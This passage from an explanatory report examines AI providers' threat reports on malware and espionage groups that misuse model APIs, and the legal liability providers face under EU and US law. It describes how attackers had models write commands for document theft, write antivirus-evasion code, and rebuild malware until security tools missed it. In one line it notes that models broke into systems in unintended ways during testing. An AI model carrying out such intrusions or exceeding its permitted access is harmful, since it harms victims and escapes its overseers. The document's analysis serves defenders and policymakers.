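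That report omits the number of accounts banned, the date the campaign began, and how many of the 30 targets were warned. It also contains no indicators of compromise (technical details, such as an attacker's internet addresses, that defenders can look for on their own networks). Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised this omission. Without indicators, a company that feared it was one of the 30 had no way to check unless Anthropic contacted it.

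The critics also argued that existing security tools should catch much of this activity. Anthropic's description partly supports this, because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Fingerprints of those tools would have been little help because legitimate testers use them too. The attackers' addresses and the dates of the attacks would have been more useful.

Anthropic also corrected an early summary that put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second. The corrected version describes thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody outside the company could have found the mistake from the published evidence.

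### How recent reports compare

Google's threat analysts published five reports in their series on the misuse of AI between November 2025 and November 2026. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reports of 8 September and 16 November cover other companies' tools as well as Gemini, which gives Google a wider view than a company that looks only at its own model's traffic.

The table compares five cases from three companies' reports. Microsoft's report on SesameOp includes OpenAI's part in that investigation.

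| Case and publisher | Who found it | How long it ran | Accounts closed | Victims warned | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX, Google | Google, from malware samples | Unknown | Unspecified "assets" | No known victims | The malware's name and behaviour |
| SesameOp, Microsoft | Microsoft, while investigating a break-in | Attackers were present for several months | One account and one key | The victim already knew of the break-in | A search for network defenders |
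| GTG-1002, Anthropic | Anthropic | Start date not given | Number not given | Some, but number not given | A description of the methods |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic | Anthropic | About three weeks on one stolen key | Number not given | Yes, but number not given | Attackers' addresses and Telegram group numbers |
| French-speaking hacktivist, Anthropic | Anthropic | A month on stolen keys | Number not given | Not stated | Attacker's addresses and web domains |

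Companies describe attackers' methods much more clearly than they count their own actions. Only the SesameOp case has a clear number of closed accounts. The "assets" Google refers to could be one API key or a hundred accounts, so it is hard to judge how much the company disrupted.

Anthropic's September 2026 report clearly improves on its account of GTG-1002 because, for several cyber cases, it lists the attackers' IP addresses, along with web domains or the places where they sent stolen data. Network defenders can search their old records for these, which also lets them partly check Anthropic's claims.

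Providers can say who found a case without saying where the first alert came from. That information is useful because, if most first alerts come from customers or journalists, a provider's own monitoring is weaker than its list of successful cases suggests. Anthropic says it identified these cyber cases, but usually doesn't say whether a classifier, a customer or another company first alerted it. It was more open about a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, where its review began with a tip from investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project.

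Anthropic banned 832 accounts for violating its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 65 to 70 a month. It found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. The case studies in the September report's cyber section cover only about half a dozen groups, which Anthropic chose because they were unusual.

According to OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, the company had disrupted and publicly reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That total can't be compared with Anthropic's 832 accounts, because one network may use a single account or hundreds. Neither total shows how many accounts the company investigated and cleared, or how many customers it banned by mistake.

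### What the reports can prove

A threat report can prove that a kind of misuse is possible and that somebody has tried it. Its evidence is strongest when the provider doesn't control all of it. Anyone with a sample of PROMPTFLUX can test Google's description of it, but almost all the evidence about GTG-1002 is in Anthropic's logs.

Reports by different companies can also support each other. Microsoft published research in July 2026 on a method of attacking people through hotel wifi. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used that method and had run much of its operation with Claude. Because Microsoft could examine the attack on victims' devices and Anthropic could see the group's requests to its model, their reports are better evidence together than two reports based on the same logs.

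The companies that publish these reports have a commercial interest in how they describe attacks. A model company benefits from looking vigilant, and a dramatic attack also advertises what its product can do. Anthropic sells AI, and it ended its account of GTG-1002 by urging security teams to use AI for defence. Google and Microsoft both sell security services. These interests don't make a report false, but details that others can check deserve more weight.

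Some cyber cases in Anthropic's September report have published indicators that outsiders can check. Claims about how much of an attack the model performed are harder to verify because they depend on the provider's private records. An X user quoted in The National (2026) complained that the report "cannot be verified", which is a fairer criticism of these claims than of the cases with indicators.

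Reports are least reliable as evidence of how much misuse there is. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its Fable and Mythos-class models in the period it covered. That might mean the safeguards worked, that attackers preferred less restricted models, or that the company missed something. Anthropic's rules require it to keep prompts to its strongest models, which makes the finding more informative than if the prompts were deleted immediately, but investigators can still find only what they know how to recognise.

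A rise in reported cases is just as ambiguous. If Google reported 10 malware families one year and 20 the next, attackers might have become more active, or Google might have hired more analysts.

Providers could estimate what they miss by comparing two separate searches. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of animals in a lake or forest. Suppose a provider's own monitoring finds 40 malicious accounts, outside researchers identify 20, and ten accounts are on both lists. The provider found half of the researchers' accounts, so it may have found half of all the malicious accounts. The estimated total is then:

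40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

In this invented example, the two searches found 50 different accounts between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered. If the two searches had only five accounts in common, the estimated total would be 160, and about 105 would remain undiscovered.

The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both mostly find careless attackers, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The method also needs outside researchers to identify accounts, which they often can't do from a public malware sample. Still, a rough minimum would be more useful than another list of successes, and a provider could calculate it without publishing any customer's details.

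### Reasons to withhold detail

Publishing some of the missing information would do harm. Naming a victim could embarrass an organisation that is still repairing its systems or dealing with an extortion demand. The exact wording of a malicious prompt could help other criminals, and an explanation of how a classifier caught it could help them avoid detection.

Internet addresses can also point to the wrong people. One of the criminals in Anthropic's report used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. If Anthropic published a proxy's address without a date, network defenders might block an uninvolved household, or one that had since received the address.

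Attackers also read these reports. The Russian espionage group that used Claude had AI agents watch for signs that security products had detected its malware. When the agents found any, they changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. A published file fingerprint might therefore stop detecting new attacks within hours, but it could still help an organisation find evidence in its old records that the group had broken in months earlier.

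A provider can often deal with these risks by releasing information in stages. It can give victims and national agencies the indicators immediately, share the fixed part of the prompt privately with other providers, and publish a fuller account after the attackers have lost access. If it still can't release the underlying evidence, it could let an independent investigator examine the logs and publish a conclusion.

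These reasons don't justify leaving out basic facts. A provider can usually publish the dates of the first malicious request and its discovery, the source of the first alert, the number of accounts it closed, and the number of victims it tried to warn. An attacker would learn little from them. For GTG-1002, Anthropic could have released at least the number of accounts it banned without naming a target or revealing how its classifiers work.

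## When a provider is legally responsible: the comparison with hosting companies

A ministry that lost documents to LAMEHUG would have little hope of suing the hackers, who work for the Russian state. It could more easily sue the companies that answered the malware's requests. Its chances of winning would depend largely on rules that legislators and courts developed for older kinds of business, especially hosting companies, which store other people's websites and files.

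### Binding duties and voluntary promises

Neither the EU nor the US appears to have a law requiring providers to look for malware in ordinary API traffic. The simplest claim against a provider, that it broke such a law, is therefore probably unavailable.

Article 8 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) stops governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity", as quoted in Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring*. An authority can still order a company to end a particular infringement, and a company can monitor voluntarily.

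The EU AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty. Besides reporting serious incidents, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and the EU's Code of Practice lists help with cyberattacks among the risks to consider. But these requirements concern large-scale harm from the most powerful models, and a company could meet them without checking whether a particular customer's requests come from malware.

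American courts have been reluctant to create a duty. In the US Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about terrorists' use of social media, the plaintiffs could not identify any duty requiring communication services to cut off customers after discovering illicit use. The White House has not created one either. Its executive order of June 2026 expressly avoids any licensing requirement for AI models, according to GRC Report's *White House Unveils AI Security Framework Built on Industry Cooperation*, but it directs the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting cybercrime that involves AI.

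Instead, American companies have made promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

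- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including cybersecurity risks.
- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) finds the same message in the accord's terms. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

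The accord is only a promise, and it covers malware loosely. Its language on hacking concerns models that break into systems in unintended ways, as several signatories' models had done during testing, whereas LAMEHUG's model only responded to a prompt. Hugging Face, whose service LAMEHUG used, did not sign the accord. Neither did Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, which developed three of the four models that CLOSEDQUORUM queries.

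The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a provider that advertises monitoring it does not carry out risks enforcement action, even if no law required the monitoring. Such a case would be about the false statement and would not necessarily compensate anyone whose files the malware took.

### How the law protects hosts

Even if a provider has no duty to look for misuse, it may be liable for harm it failed to stop. Hosting companies faced this problem first. They store material for millions of customers and cannot read all of it, so legislators protected them in different ways.

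Article 6 of the DSA protects a host from liability for information that a customer provides and asks it to store. The host loses this protection if it actually knows about illegal activity or content and does not act quickly to remove it or disable access. In a claim for damages, the host also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent and does not act quickly. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal material in good faith.

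Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes it easier to show that a host knew about illegal content. It requires hosts to let anyone report specific illegal items electronically. A host is treated as knowing about an item if the report would let a careful host recognise, without detailed legal analysis, that the item is illegal. CERT-UA's public alert about LAMEHUG would not meet that test for any one account, but a report containing the malware's API tokens and prompt might.

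Article 18 also requires a host to promptly report to the police any information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This duty would cover preparations to shut down a hospital's systems, but not normally the theft of an accounting firm's passwords.

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The service usually keeps this protection even after a complaint. *Platform responsibility in the European Union* contrasts this "absolute immunity" with Europe's test, which depends on what the service knew. Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and some claims about intellectual property and sex trafficking.

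Copyright is one of the exceptions and has its own notice system, which Congress added to the Copyright Act in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes two main conditions for the system's safe harbour, which protects a service from liability for its users' infringement. The service must have a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers, and if it stores users' material, it must also accept notices from copyright owners and take infringing material down. The scheme is optional, and a company that ignores it is not automatically liable.

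The DMCA is relevant as an example of how a notice system could work. It does not help victims of malware, since stolen passwords are not usually a copyright matter.

### Stored messages and generated commands

The SesameOp backdoor fits the hosting rules well. The attacker wrote the orders, and OpenAI stored them in an account at the attacker's request. Because the text was encrypted, a crime was unlikely to be apparent from it before Microsoft reported the account, and OpenAI acted once it knew.

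The comparison is imperfect even here, because the implant deleted the orders itself, so taking down content would have achieved very little. Cutting off access to the account mattered more. A notice system for model APIs would therefore have to cover accounts and keys as well as stored items.

Section 230 would probably protect OpenAI from a civil claim over SesameOp too, since somebody else provided the messages. LAMEHUG is a harder case because a model wrote the commands that copied the victim's documents, even though the attacker wrote the request.

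There is a good argument that this makes the provider an author. The DSA protects hosts from liability for information that customers provide, but Recital 18, an explanatory passage, excludes information that comes from the service itself. Section 230 likewise does not protect a company from liability for information it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or organising other people's content and so falls outside Section 230. His remark was not a ruling, and the Court decided the case without settling how far Section 230 extends.

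A provider could reply that the attacker chose the task and the model merely carried it out, much as a compiler turns a programmer's code into a working program. If that program is a virus, the compiler's maker is not considered its author. The provider's better argument is that it did not materially contribute to what made the commands unlawful, which is a test some American courts use when applying Section 230. LAMEHUG's commands, which an administrator could have run lawfully, became part of a crime because the attacker ran them on a Ukrainian official's computer without permission.

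That argument is strong for LAMEHUG but weak for PROMPTFLUX, which sent Gemini prompts openly requesting code to evade antivirus software. It also works better in the US than in the EU, where protection under Article 6 depends on who provided the information. Another weakness of the compiler comparison is that a model, unlike a compiler, can decline a job because of what the program is for, and providers train their models to do so.

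Other malware falls between these two cases. For example, x47.c has Grok pick from a list of actions the attacker wrote, which resembles a social network's algorithm choosing which post to recommend.

The companies behind LAMEHUG's answers would also be in different legal positions. Hugging Face could claim the DSA's separate protection for services that only carry information, though it did more than a phone company because it directed the request to a separate host. That host is in the most difficult position because its computers produced the commands. Alibaba, which developed the model, did not handle the request.

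Some scholars doubt that the hosting rules still suit even hosting companies. In *To Host or Not to Host*, van de Kerkhof argues that hosts enjoy a seemingly widening exemption although they have become key infrastructure for public debate and run sophisticated moderation systems. A model provider has more control than a host, because it can change how its model answers. This is a reason not to extend the exemption to commands a model generates merely because the model is also an online service.

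A provider outside the hosting rules would lose both the safe harbour in Article 6 and the protection of Article 8, which bans general monitoring duties only for intermediaries. The EU would therefore be freer to make the provider inspect its traffic. But losing the safe harbour would not by itself make the provider liable. A victim would still have to show that the provider did something for which the law awards compensation.

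### Knowingly helping a wrongdoer

One such claim is aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for knowingly helping someone else do wrong. *Taamneh* is the main modern precedent. In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American anti-terrorism law, alleging that the companies had let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms for years.

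The family had to show that ISIS had committed a wrongful act, that the companies had been generally aware of their role in its illegal activity, and that they had knowingly and substantially assisted the attack itself. The US Supreme Court accepted that the family had alleged the first two but unanimously rejected the claim on the third. Nobody alleged that the attackers had planned the shooting on the platforms, and the companies had treated ISIS much like any other user.

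The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. But it called for strong evidence of both when the main complaint is that a company failed to act. Otherwise, the justices reasoned, any communications company would be liable for any crime merely for knowing that criminals used its service and failing to stop them.

A model provider would rely on that reasoning and should win on a first request, because LAMEHUG's operators got no special treatment from a service open to everybody. But the link between service and harm is much closer than in *Taamneh*, because each answer to LAMEHUG supplied the commands for a particular theft. A recruiting video may have had nothing to do with the nightclub attack. Answering is also an act, so a victim could dispute that the provider merely failed to act. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023)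 notes that the Court left room for future claims where the help is more "direct, active, and substantial".

The US Supreme Court returned to the subject on 25 March 2026 in a copyright case, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music businesses sent Cox 163,148 notices about internet addresses that people had used to share music illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, and could cut them off after 13 notices.

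Sony pointed out that Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury sided with Sony and awarded it $1 billion.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended that use. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the company encouraged infringement or that it offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it is not enough. Sony argued that this rule made the DMCA's safe harbour pointless, but the majority answered that the DMCA only creates defences and does not make anyone liable.

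A general-purpose model has substantial lawful uses, so its provider would avoid liability under the *Cox* test unless it encouraged crime, for example by advertising the model to ransomware gangs. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies when users infringe copyright. The ruling does not directly govern a claim over stolen documents, because the justices were interpreting copyright law. A state court deciding an ordinary claim for damages could take a different view.

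A separate opinion by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, may be more useful in malware cases because it draws on general legal principles that also apply outside copyright. The two justices agreed that Cox should win but would have kept aiding and abetting as a basis for liability in copyright cases. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the majority may have ruled out that basis.

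In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent from what someone knew. If a person hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, a court may find that they intended to help, even if they hoped nobody would be hurt. But the knowledge must be specific. She cited the Court's 2025 rejection of Mexico's claim against American gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew that some dealers illegally supplied drug cartels but, by Mexico's account, did not know which dealers did so.

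Cox had a similar gap in its knowledge. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might have been a member of the household, a guest or a neighbour with the wi-fi password. Some connections served whole universities or smaller internet companies.

An API key resembles a Cox internet connection in that it does not identify the person using it, and a gateway's key may serve hundreds of people. But a provider can often separate malicious requests from the rest, which Cox could not do. Once a researcher has supplied LAMEHUG's exact prompt, the provider can recognise later requests that contain it and refuse only those, without cutting off the key's owner. The provider still would not know the attacker's name, which Sotomayor's opinion suggests a claimant will often need, but it would know what the requested answer was for, which is closer to her example of the gun.

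Claims based on a statute may also be difficult if the statute doesn't expressly make one person liable for another's wrong. The *Cox* majority observed that Congress usually says so when it wants that result. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue "the violator" and does not mention people who helped, so a victim would probably do better with a claim under state law.

### Negligence

Negligence does not require intent. The victim must prove that the provider owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

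The first obstacle is duty, because English and American courts do not usually make one person responsible for protecting strangers from another person's crimes. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, or created the danger. The owner of a stolen key has a contract with the provider, although it may limit what the owner can claim. The person whose documents LAMEHUG copied has no relationship with the provider.

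That person would have to argue that the provider created a danger by answering the malware's requests. This argument has become easier to make as providers have published more reports on how criminals misuse their models, because a company cannot plausibly call a crime unforeseeable after describing several examples of it. But foreseeable harm does not always create a duty of care, and many courts refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, which are the usual result of data theft.

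Causation depends on what would have happened if the provider had refused, and the malware families differ a great deal:

- A refusal would have stopped LAMEHUG from collecting documents. The provider could reply that the malware's authors would then have written the commands themselves, which would have taken a competent programmer minutes.
- PROMPTSPY's operator could control the phone without Gemini. A victim whose PIN the malware captured would struggle to connect the loss to the model, unless the PIN was captured only because Gemini had helped the malware to stay open.
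- In the earlier example of CLOSEDQUORUM's tied vote, some attack went ahead whichever single company withdrew, so each of the four could say that its own answer made no difference.

When several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm, courts can hold a defendant responsible for a substantial contribution. With CLOSEDQUORUM, this could keep the four companies from each avoiding responsibility by pointing to the other three. A model's contribution is harder to determine if it voted for "persist" when the other models would have chosen "steal".

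A careless provider can also avoid liability if the court treats the attacker's crime as the legal cause of the loss. Judges are less likely to accept this defence when the provider failed to take a precaution meant to prevent that kind of crime, such as acting on a report about a malicious key.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

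The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company cannot exclude its liability under the directive by contract, or reduce it merely because a third party contributed to the damage. If a model were defective, the attacker's involvement alone would therefore not reduce the provider's liability.

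Most victims of malware could not claim under the directive. Only natural persons are eligible, which excludes ministries and companies. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover data leaks, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss. It also excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work.

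The Ukrainian ministries would therefore not qualify even if they were in the EU, both because they are not natural persons and because LAMEHUG copied their documents without destroying them. NIK C2's theft of passwords would not qualify either. Ransomware that encrypted a family's photographs might qualify, unless the family could restore them from a backup at no cost.

Such a family would still have to prove that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's recitals include some careless misuse in this, but one of them describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". An extortionist's use is predictable but not lawful. A provider could also argue that its model gave the extortionist only information, which the directive does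 not count as a product.

Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Disclosure would let a victim obtain prompts and safety records that outsiders don't normally see, but a provider with a zero-retention contract might have no prompts to disclose.

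Providers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. It could protect the first provider to encounter a new technique, but is unlikely to protect one that received the same prompt a year after a public alert.

Finally, the directive applies only to products that reach the market after its start date, and every model in the documented cases was released before then. A substantial modification counts as a new product, so a major update to an existing model might bring it under the new rules. Courts will probably have to decide which updates are substantial.

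### Sanctioned hosts and Microsoft's lawsuit

Governments act against hosting companies that knowingly serve criminals. In February 2025 the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that supplied servers to criminals who used the LockBit ransomware. In July the US Treasury Department sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host, for serving ransomware gangs and operators of password-stealing malware. Security researchers call such companies "bulletproof" hosts because they ignore complaints and help customers stay online.

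Sanctions freeze a company's assets within the sanctioning country's reach and forbid that country's citizens and businesses to deal with the company. The government can impose sanctions without first winning a trial, so they are faster than a lawsuit but give the accused fewer safeguards. They also do not compensate victims.

Among the businesses in the known malware cases, a reseller such as Jet Night, which sold access to stolen accounts, most closely resembles a bulletproof host. An ordinary model provider that misses an implant has little in common with Zservers. It would look more like Zservers if it repeatedly received precise reports but left the accounts open and continued to take payment.

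Microsoft was in the opposite position when it sued Storm-2139, a network that abused its Azure OpenAI Service. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' API keys to generate illicit content. It found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network that altered what generative AI services could do and resold access to them. The network gave buyers detailed instructions for making harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024.

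The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected to the network. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that the seizure helped Microsoft investigate further. After the court unsealed the documents in January, some members of the group began to blame one another, and people in its chat channels published personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft prepared to refer the case to law enforcement in the US and abroad.

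A lawsuit can reveal more than the provider's own records show. Microsoft alleged in its complaint that a defendant who appeared to live in Hong Kong had a version of the group's relay software designed for Google's cloud and what looked like stolen Google keys. That information would have been useful to Google, which was not a party to the case.

Storm-2139 used stolen keys to make images, not to run malware that calls a model, but the theft put Microsoft in a similar position to a provider whose customer's key is found in an implant. Microsoft's lawsuit worked because the network depended on a website that a court could order someone to hand over. An implant that contacts only the provider's API leaves less to seize. The case also took about five months to reach court, which is far too slow to protect anyone from LAMEHUG, so a provider would have to disable the keys before suing.

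Filing a lawsuit does not protect a company from being sued itself. A customer whose key was stolen, or a person in one of the images, could argue that Microsoft should have noticed sooner. The prompt investigation and the lawsuit would help Microsoft argue that it had not been indifferent.

### One attack at three states of knowledge

Suppose an attacker opens an account with an American provider that also sells to Europeans. The attacker's malware, modelled on LAMEHUG, uses the provider's API to request commands that copy a person's files and then delete the originals. It runs on one computer the first day and on ten more each day after that, and it always sends the same prompt.

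On day 22 a researcher sends the provider the key and the prompt. The provider's staff confirm the report that day but do not pause the key until day 32. In those ten days, 100 more people lose their files.

Three of the victims are freelance photographers in Berlin, attacked on days 1, 15 and 25. Each loses family photographs, client work and some saved passwords. On day 1, the provider has no sign of the attack. By day 15, the same words have arrived from about 140 addresses, which the provider could have noticed, and on day 25 it has specific notice.

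The table gives each victim's likely position if the provider released its model after 9 December 2026. The entries are inferences from the rules above.

| Rule | Day 1: no sign | Day 15: signs it could have noticed | Day 25: specific notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU hosting exemption, if it covers generated commands | Protects the provider | Probably protects it, unless staff had seen facts that made the crime apparent | Lost, because the provider did not act quickly |
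| US Section 230, if it covers generated commands | Protects the provider | Protects the provider | Protects it from most civil claims, but not from federal criminal law |
| Aiding and abetting | No claim | No claim | Arguable |
| Negligence | No carelessness | Arguably careless, but duty and causation are doubtful | Clearly careless, but duty and causation are still doubtful |
| EU product liability | Possible claim for the family photographs | The same | The same |

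Specific notice makes the largest difference. On day 25 the provider knows which requests come from the malware and what the answers will do, but keeps sending them. Under the *Cox* majority's approach, even continuing with this knowledge might not establish intent, since the provider neither encouraged the attack nor offered a service meant for it. Sotomayor's approach is more favourable to the victim. A court deciding a case outside copyright could follow either approach.

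The victim on day 15 would have the most contested case. Nobody at the provider had noticed the 140 addresses, so she could not recover damages under a rule that requires actual knowledge. A negligence claim would depend on what a reasonable provider would have noticed, and an expert could testify that counting repeated prompts costs little. The provider could answer that popular apps also send the same prompt from thousands of addresses.

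All three victims have the same product liability claim, because liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on what the provider knew. If they proved the defect, they could recover the value of the family photographs. They could not recover for the client work, because they used those files professionally, or for the passwords, because the malware leaked them rather than destroying them.

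If the account had belonged to a business whose key had been stolen, the provider would have had a better reason for some delay. That would not have justified waiting ten days, because the provider could have blocked the reported prompt without closing the account. If the malware had used the account only to pass on the attacker's orders, as SesameOp did, the provider would have a much stronger claim to both hosting protections on days 1 and 15.

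### Proposals for a duty of care or a safe harbour

These rules can reward a provider for knowing less. If its staff investigate suspicious prompts, they may learn something that ends its legal protection, a risk the provider avoids by deleting every prompt. Article 7 of the DSA reduces this problem by protecting voluntary investigations, but a host still has to act on any illegal content it finds.

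A duty of care would make a provider liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, regardless of what it knew. California's legislature passed a version in 2024, Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Its thresholds were too high to cover any of the malware in the documented cases, so a duty aimed at implants would have to apply to much smaller harms.

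In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims, both businesses and individuals, to prove that a company's fault had caused harm through an AI system. The directive would have filled part of the gap that the product liability rules leave, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A conditional safe harbour instead protects companies that take precautions. In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes suggested limiting Section 230's protection to online services that take reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses.

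For a model API, reasonable steps might include comparing prompts across accounts, accepting reports from researchers at a published address, and pausing a confirmed malicious key within a day. The provider in the Berlin example would then lose its protection on day 23. Its protection on day 15 would depend on whether its system for comparing prompts was reasonable, even though that system had missed this case.

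Supporters can point to the DMCA, which gave internet companies a reason to build notice systems without requiring them. Clear conditions would also help small providers, who cannot afford a court case to settle what "reasonable" means. A company that had met the conditions could also share its findings without worrying that they might be used against it.

*Cox* weakens this plan, however, because a safe harbour is valuable only to a company that would otherwise risk liability. Cox's lawyer conceded in court that, under the rule the majority adopted, the DMCA's protection for internet access companies would have no effect, and Sotomayor warned that Cox was now free to abandon its system of warnings. If AI providers are already unlikely to lose a lawsuit over malware, offering them protection in exchange for monitoring will not persuade many to monitor. Legislators would have to create the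 liability first, and providers would oppose that much more strongly than the safe harbour.

Liability could also make providers too cautious. In the earlier detection example, a first check flagged about 1,095 keys, of which only 95 were malicious. Suppose a provider had to pay $10,000 for each malicious key it flagged but left running, and earned $200 from each innocent customer. Leaving all the keys running would cost $950,000, while closing them all would cost about $200,000 in lost business. The provider would close them all, and about 1,000 innocent customers would lose access. A law could counter this by also making the provider liable for careless closures, or by requiring it to investigate before closing any key.

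Privacy groups would object to any condition that requires providers to read more of what their customers send. A safe harbour tied to monitoring is formally voluntary, but if no company can get insurance without that protection, the effect is close to the general monitoring that Article 8 forbids governments to impose on hosts. Customers with zero-retention contracts might have to choose between confidentiality and a provider with legal protection. Conditions that a provider can meet by checking fingerprints and account records would intrude less, but those checks would miss malware like NIK C2, whose operator types new prompts.

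Another problem is who decides what is reasonable. If legislators write a list of precautions, it will soon be out of date. A 2024 list might have included a classifier that checks each request separately, and HONESTCUE's innocent-looking prompt would have passed that check. If judges decide after each attack, providers will not know in advance what they have to do. Independent auditors could apply a standard that changes with the evidence, and the White House accord already calls for outside audits of the signatories' controls. But the signatories would choose and pay their own auditors, so a court would need some other reason to trust the result.
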